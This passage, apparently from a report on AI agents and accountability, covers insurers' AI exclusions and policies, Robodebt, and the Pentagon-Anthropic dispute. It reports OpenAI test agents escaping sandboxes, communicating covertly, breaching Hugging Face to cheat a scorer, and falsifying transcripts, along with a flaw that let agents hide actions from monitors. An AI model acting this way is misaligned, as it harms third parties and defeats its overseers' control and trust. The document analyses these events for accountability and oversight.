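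When a state accepts a form, the insurer may use it there but doesn't have to, so a form can be in force without being part of anyone's policy. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. Insurers may file early to keep their options open or to start a state's approval period. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, aicentral reports, and a spokesman later said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

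Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The Bloomberg Law article refers to a "limited rollout" so far. An insurer that excludes too much may lose customers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. As in the toy model, it is harder to refuse a company that can shop around.

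State regulators have rejected less than 1 percent of the filings and approved just over 41 percent, according to Insuraviews. Most have been neither approved nor rejected. The rejections were for faults such as overly broad wording or a missing definition of generative AI.

Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers, by contrast, are generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. A company's general liability policy could therefore exclude an accident that its cyber policy covers.

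### Policies that name agents

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers losses caused by AI. The German insurer and reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, both to companies that develop the models and to companies that use them. Michael von Gablenz, its head of AI insurance, regards some error as unavoidable because AI systems are statistical models, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). This doesn't give insurers a reason to refuse cover, since nobody would need a policy if errors never happened.

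The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, combines insurance with testing. According to Fortune (2025), the company publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and arranges for independent auditors to try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. The price of cover depends on how safe the agent turns out to be. Testing addresses the weakness in the bookkeeping example, since an insurer can charge for an agent's autonomy only if it can see how much autonomy the agent has.

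However, an insurer that collects $7,500 a year from a bookkeeper can't spend $20,000 auditing the bookkeeper's agent. Testing a product once for all its customers is cheaper, but won't show what passwords a particular customer has given the agent. Cowbell offers a cheaper source of information through software connectors that give businesses using tools such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini access to its AI risk factors.

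Cowbell's policy, which goes on sale on 1 January 2027, is the one most directly about autonomy. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" triggers cover. An incident occurs when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, produces inaccurate output or is manipulated. The policy may pay to investigate and contain the incident, replace money the business can't recover, and cover usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It may also cover third-party claims, including those for bodily injury.

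An agent can exceed its authority only if somebody has defined that authority, so the trigger gives a business a reason to write limits down. But a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model, like those in the four well-known accidents, could help a business claim on its insurance without making an accident any less likely. It therefore matters whether Cowbell's underwriters look for limits that the software enforces, such as restricted credentials, or accept written rules. Cowbell's announcement gives no figures for how much a more autonomous agent adds to the premium.

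Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, which in the United States generally means that state regulators do not approve the wording or the price. Trades Coverage found no admitted policy that replaces the coverage that the ISO exclusions remove for contractors. Its count of exclusions leaves out the non-admitted market, which may have many more.

Other affirmative policies are narrower. The lawyers in Bloomberg Law warn that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The declared-purpose condition resembles the FDA's limits on IDx-DR, and it gives a company a reason to ask its insurer before it gives an agent new kinds of work. The black-box exclusion could rule out nearly any agent built on a language model, because even the developers can't fully explain the model's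 outputs.

### Insurers as private regulators

The case for expecting insurers to restrain agents comes from *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012). Any regulator needs information to set standards, decide who may act, check what happened and determine who pays. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers are in some areas better than governments at collecting it. Insurers also have stronger incentives. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue note that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, and one that overcharges careful customers may lose them to a rival.

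The argument suits AI agents in some ways. A regulator can't examine every company's configuration, but an insurer can ask about it at each renewal and doesn't need a new law when the technology changes. An insurer can also vary the premium with the agent's autonomy, whereas a permit usually just allows or forbids something. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) likewise expect premiums tied to safety standards and certification to reward responsible developers.

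The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical that insurance can replace regulation. They think most of the measures insurers take against moral hazard, such as conditions and deductibles, only partly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. To replace regulation, insurers would have to reduce risk below the level that would exist without insurance, and Abraham and Schwarcz see large obstacles to that.

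The two sides disagree partly about how careful a company would be without insurance. A large, solvent company that bears all its own losses is already careful, and insurance will seldom make it more so. But the bookkeeping firm had so little to lose that it dropped the accountant's review when it was uninsured, and a premium that reflected the full harm led it to keep the review. Insurance can therefore reduce risk when the policyholder couldn't pay for the damage itself.

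But such a firm would be unlikely to buy the policy voluntarily. Without insurance or a reviewer, it expects to lose $10,000 a year but saves $40,000, while full cover with a reviewer costs $7,500 and saves nothing. It would need pressure from its clients, its lender or the law. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument is considerably stronger where such a requirement exists.

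Insurance can also encourage firms to give agents more autonomy instead of restraining them. Weil and colleagues count it as a benefit that insurance could let firms too small to bear a loss themselves make uncertain AI investments. A firm that had kept its payments manual out of fear might connect an agent once Cowbell promised to cover unapproved transfers. That could be worthwhile if the agent is reliable.

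An exclusion influences behavior much less precisely than a price does, and it doesn't forbid anything. If the bookkeeper's insurer excludes AI losses, the firm is uninsured again, and letting the agent file alone is again the profitable choice. A wealthier firm would have a reason to be careful, since it would now bear the whole loss. But a broad exclusion gives even that firm no guidance on what to change. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, from another insurance broker, describes an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might argue that the exclusion applies even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. If that argument succeeded, a contractor would be uninsured whether or not it checked its drawings.

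Insuraviews expects insurers to split their exclusions over time, with some restoring cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can audit. Such a clause would reward oversight, but only in companies that know about it.

Many companies may not know that they have lost cover. Kenneally told Hinton that companies have lost protection "unbeknownst to them", often without notice. She also cautioned that a filed exclusion may never have been applied, so the number of companies affected is uncertain. Small firms are more likely to be unaware, because, as Rosanes notes of construction, large companies employ risk managers who follow such filings, while smaller contractors depend on their broker to notice. An owner who wrongly believes that the policy covers the agent is subject to the same moral hazard as an insured owner, but has no cover for the losses.

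There are a few signs that insurers restrain agents. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests models before it agrees to cover them and avoids anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. These are among the consequential uses that Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to hold back, although an insurer's refusal stops a clinic only if the clinic can't find cover elsewhere and won't operate without it. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax that a commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as a regular employee and had to take a special policy instead. The most direct evidence would be a case where someone reduced an agent's autonomy to get a policy or a lower premium. Neither example shows this, and with so few affirmative policies there has been little opportunity to collect such evidence.

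The biggest AI developers depend least on insurers. They have enough money to cover many liabilities themselves, and the available policies are tiny compared with the losses these companies could cause. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says they would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An insurer's refusal could close a clinic, but it wouldn't stop one of these developers from releasing its next agent. A small policy can still help the developer by showing investors and regulators that an outsider has tested the system and is willing to risk money on it.

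Insurance might influence these companies through their executives instead. The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny directors personal liability cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not put them in writing.

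## When the institution is the reckless party

The AI developers that insurers are least able to restrain are themselves institutions, with lawyers, security staff and written safety policies. The argument that hospitals and banks will restrict agents assumes that institutions are more careful than the boldest individual users. An Australian welfare scheme, a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic all give reason to doubt that assumption.

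### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that demanded money back from Australian welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme used arithmetic on income records, not an AI agent.

The arithmetic was wrong for many people. Benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the scheme took their income for a whole financial year and spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the alleged debt came from the difference between this averaged income and the income people had reported while on benefits.

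In an example with simplified, invented rates, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn beyond that. A student with no earnings claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, then stops claiming and works for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. The student earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

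| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The student reported everything correctly and still gets a bill for A$5,525. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings are steady all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially vulnerable because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so disputing a debt could require payslips several years old.

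The government had plenty of warning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, pointed out the mistake in 2017, though he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

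Several outside bodies could have objected to the scheme, and some did. People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ruled against averaging in numerous cases. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme survived those decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies. A tribunal decision could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the same formula for everyone else. The Royal Commission later criticised two of the watchdogs, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The government did not stop raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019, while a recipient, Deanna Amato, was challenging her debt in the Federal Court.

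By then the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was about A$4,300 per person. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. One of the commission's 57 recommendations was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that a sealed chapter referred individuals for possible civil and criminal action.

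Summer Yue lost her own emails when she trusted her agent too much, whereas the officials and ministers behind Robodebt received none of its bills. Their institution also made the error much larger than a private person could have, since one choice of formula affected hundreds of thousands of households. The case is little evidence about the reliability of AI, because anyone could find the flaw by doing the arithmetic by hand. It is better evidence of how long an institution can keep using a system after people have told it that the system is wrong.

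### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an experimental one it never meant to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. During the tests, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where they could run code. They were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they could install software through an internal package service that had internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads used the same credential for that service. Feng and colleagues would mostly confine fully autonomous agents to closed environments, and OpenAI believed it had done so.

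According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also ran without the safety classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its customers' agents have. Removing some of these checks was deliberate and sensible, since a model that refuses dangerous requests won't show what it could do if someone bypassed the refusals. But OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, which read the reasoning a model writes before acting and needn't interfere with the measurement.

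OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around its commercial product could make agents over a hundred times less prone to attack infrastructure in this test. Both estimates may be somewhat too favorable, because OpenAI made them afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and had used that knowledge to improve the monitoring techniques in its investigation.

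METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many of those involved had been given impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

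The attackers were therefore a few percent of the agents at most. Some of the others saw what was going on and declined to take part. Their refusals didn't help much once a few agents had found a way out and told the rest, just as most employees' caution doesn't help much once one of them lends out a hospital password.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI's own customers were unaffected. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

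OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who handled the July alarm |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
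| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and began to close the known holes |
| 7 July | The service back in use with new restrictions | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | A new security alert, after the breach of Hugging Face | Investigated, stopped the evaluation and found the connection the next day |

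Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. I find the restart on 7 July the hardest decision to defend. After repairing the package service, OpenAI ran the same kind of test again without the monitors, even though its agents had already shown that they would attack the service. As in the Kiro outage at AWS, people could have said no, but the agents didn't need their agreement to act.

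This account of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had three people at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI chose what they would study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period studied as 7 to 13 July. METR puts the formal start at 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it was aware while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but they concern the agents. Nobody independent has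 published a comparable study of the staff.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had this problem. It disclosed the same month that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Who had a say beforehand

As far as the public record shows, no regulator, court or insurer had to approve OpenAI's test or could have refused it. Hugging Face had the most to lose and did not know about the test.

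The most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists its main duties. Developers must publish reports on their models, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The state may therefore learn something about a developer's internal work, but the law doesn't require the developer to wait for a response before proceeding. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

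*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 deliberately leaves developers to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report defends this approach as a way to collect evidence for later laws. For the July test, the law relied first on developers' own risk management, and a check by public bodies would have come too late.

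According to Mission Local, California said that even SB 53's duty to report incidents did not apply, because the breach fell below the law's threshold. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, which sounds close to the second kind. But OpenAI found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, with little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

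OpenAI has since asked California to legally require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for this kind of incident. It had opposed an earlier California bill in 2024. Its new request is in effect an admission that the law had largely let OpenAI decide for itself how to act.

Courts and insurers get involved mainly after the damage is done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police about the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Stewarts explains that a developer's errors policy would generally apply only if someone alleged a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Showing that an agent had "gone rogue" would probably not be enough. An insurer could have made monitoring a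 condition of such a policy, but nothing published suggests this. Outsiders can't rule it out because insurance contracts are usually private.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic tried to act as a gatekeeper over how the Pentagon, its customer, used Claude, and the Pentagon objected. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

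Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. In this report's terms, it was accusing its customer of wanting permission to over-delegate lethal decisions.

The Pentagon was worried about a different kind of reliability, namely whether Claude would perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and that the two sides had disagreed over a sensitive operation abroad. The Pentagon answers for its operations and knows them better than a software company does, so it has a fairly strong claim to final authority by Wang's standard. Anthropic's best reply is that a developer may know more than any customer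 about how its model fails.

In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove a company's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over each in a different court.

- In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. The law behind it concerns an adversary who might sabotage government systems. Lin found that the government had instead punished Anthropic for its criticism.
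- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorised. It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the wording of the law.

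The two rulings can both stand because they involve different laws, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. The judges delayed its effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

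Neither ruling decides whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. The dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon has let an AI model choose targets alone, since the Pentagon may be insisting on a right it doesn't plan to use. The clearest harm so far is to Anthropic's business. The case is still bad news for anyone who relies on suppliers as gatekeepers. Replit and Railway could tighten their rules for everyone, but their customers had little power over them. A government can exclude a supplier that refuses its request, then ask a rival for the same thing.

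### Why institutions take these risks

Competition is the most obvious reason. In February 2026, the month it broke with the Pentagon, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it also lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their commitments.

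A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, and in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, none is. If every developer adopted the same condition, they could all lack adequate safeguards in such a race without any of them having promised to stop.

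Competition can't be the whole explanation. The Department of Human Services paid welfare without competitors, though it did have a budget measure that was supposed to bring in money, which may have had a similar effect. OpenAI has published nothing to show that it restarted its tests in July because of a competitor.

A second cause is divided responsibility, where several people each see part of the danger and nobody puts the parts together. Suppose an evaluation has a 2 percent chance of being out of control, and three independent warnings are each five times as likely if it is than if it isn't. Someone who sees one warning should put the chance at about 9 percent, and may reasonably let the run continue. Someone who sees all three should put it at about 72 percent and stop the run. If three teams each receive one warning and don't share it, the organisation may let the run continue even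 though each team acted sensibly on what it knew.

This fits part of what happened at OpenAI, where one team noticed the forbidden communication in May and the leaders in July did not grasp its significance. It also fits Robodebt, where one department developed the scheme, another department's minister promoted it and a tribunal heard appeals one by one. But it doesn't explain what happened on 27 June. The responders that day had traced the alert to an evaluation and knew that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network, but the advice was still that the run could continue.

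The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process that might explain such advice. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. Vaughan calls what followed the normalization of deviance:

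1. Engineers find something that their design did not allow for, such as damage to a seal.
2. They investigate, and conclude that the risk is acceptable.
3. The next flights come back safely.
4. The damage now counts as normal, and people judge the next, slightly worse case against it.

This sequence can happen without anyone breaking a rule or ignoring safety. People compare each step with the one before it and lose track of the original standard. The third step is the weak point, because a few safe returns, like an employer's short error-free trial, are little evidence that a practice is safe. If a practice has a 5 percent chance of disaster each time, ten uses in a row will still go well about 60 percent of the time, and those ten uses will feel like a track record to the people involved.

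At OpenAI, agents had crossed their boundaries in May and June without any known harm to outsiders, and staff may have come to see this as something agents do in such tests. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice of 27 June, and a tired responder could have made a simple mistake. In July the company took the service down and changed its rules, which is more than it would have done if it regarded a breach as normal. But it seems to have considered the agents' behaviour tolerable, because it repaired the service they had attacked and set them to work again.

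Robodebt fits Vaughan's pattern less well. The harm was visible from early on because people were complaining about it, but the complaints came from outside and had little effect on those in charge.

OpenAI's new rules address the last two causes by setting out when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is now on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June it seems to have been on those who wanted to stop.

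### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI also took some cautious steps in 2026. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

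After the restart, a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Then, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence of restraint in the episode. The pauses followed failures, whereas OpenAI acted before any customer could use the model. It did so in a very competitive market and, as far as anyone has reported, without a regulator's order.

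The same facts also show how much depended on OpenAI, which decided when to pause, what it had to repair and when the repairs were good enough. A different management, or the same one with less money, could have decided otherwise without breaking any promise to an outside body. Under the model of four gatekeepers, OpenAI is both the applicant and the only gatekeeper. It sometimes refuses, whereas the founders of PocketOS and SaaStr had no one to refuse them, but no one independent checks its decisions.

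OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting its training environments off from the internet and setting teams of its own agents to try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives this account and reports two less reassuring developments.

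On 22 October METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

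OpenAI has also been searching its models' past activity since July, and has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did something unauthorised. The number doesn't show how serious those incidents were, and some may have been trivial. Hugging Face found its intruders by itself, but many other organisations may have learned of theirs only through OpenAI's search.
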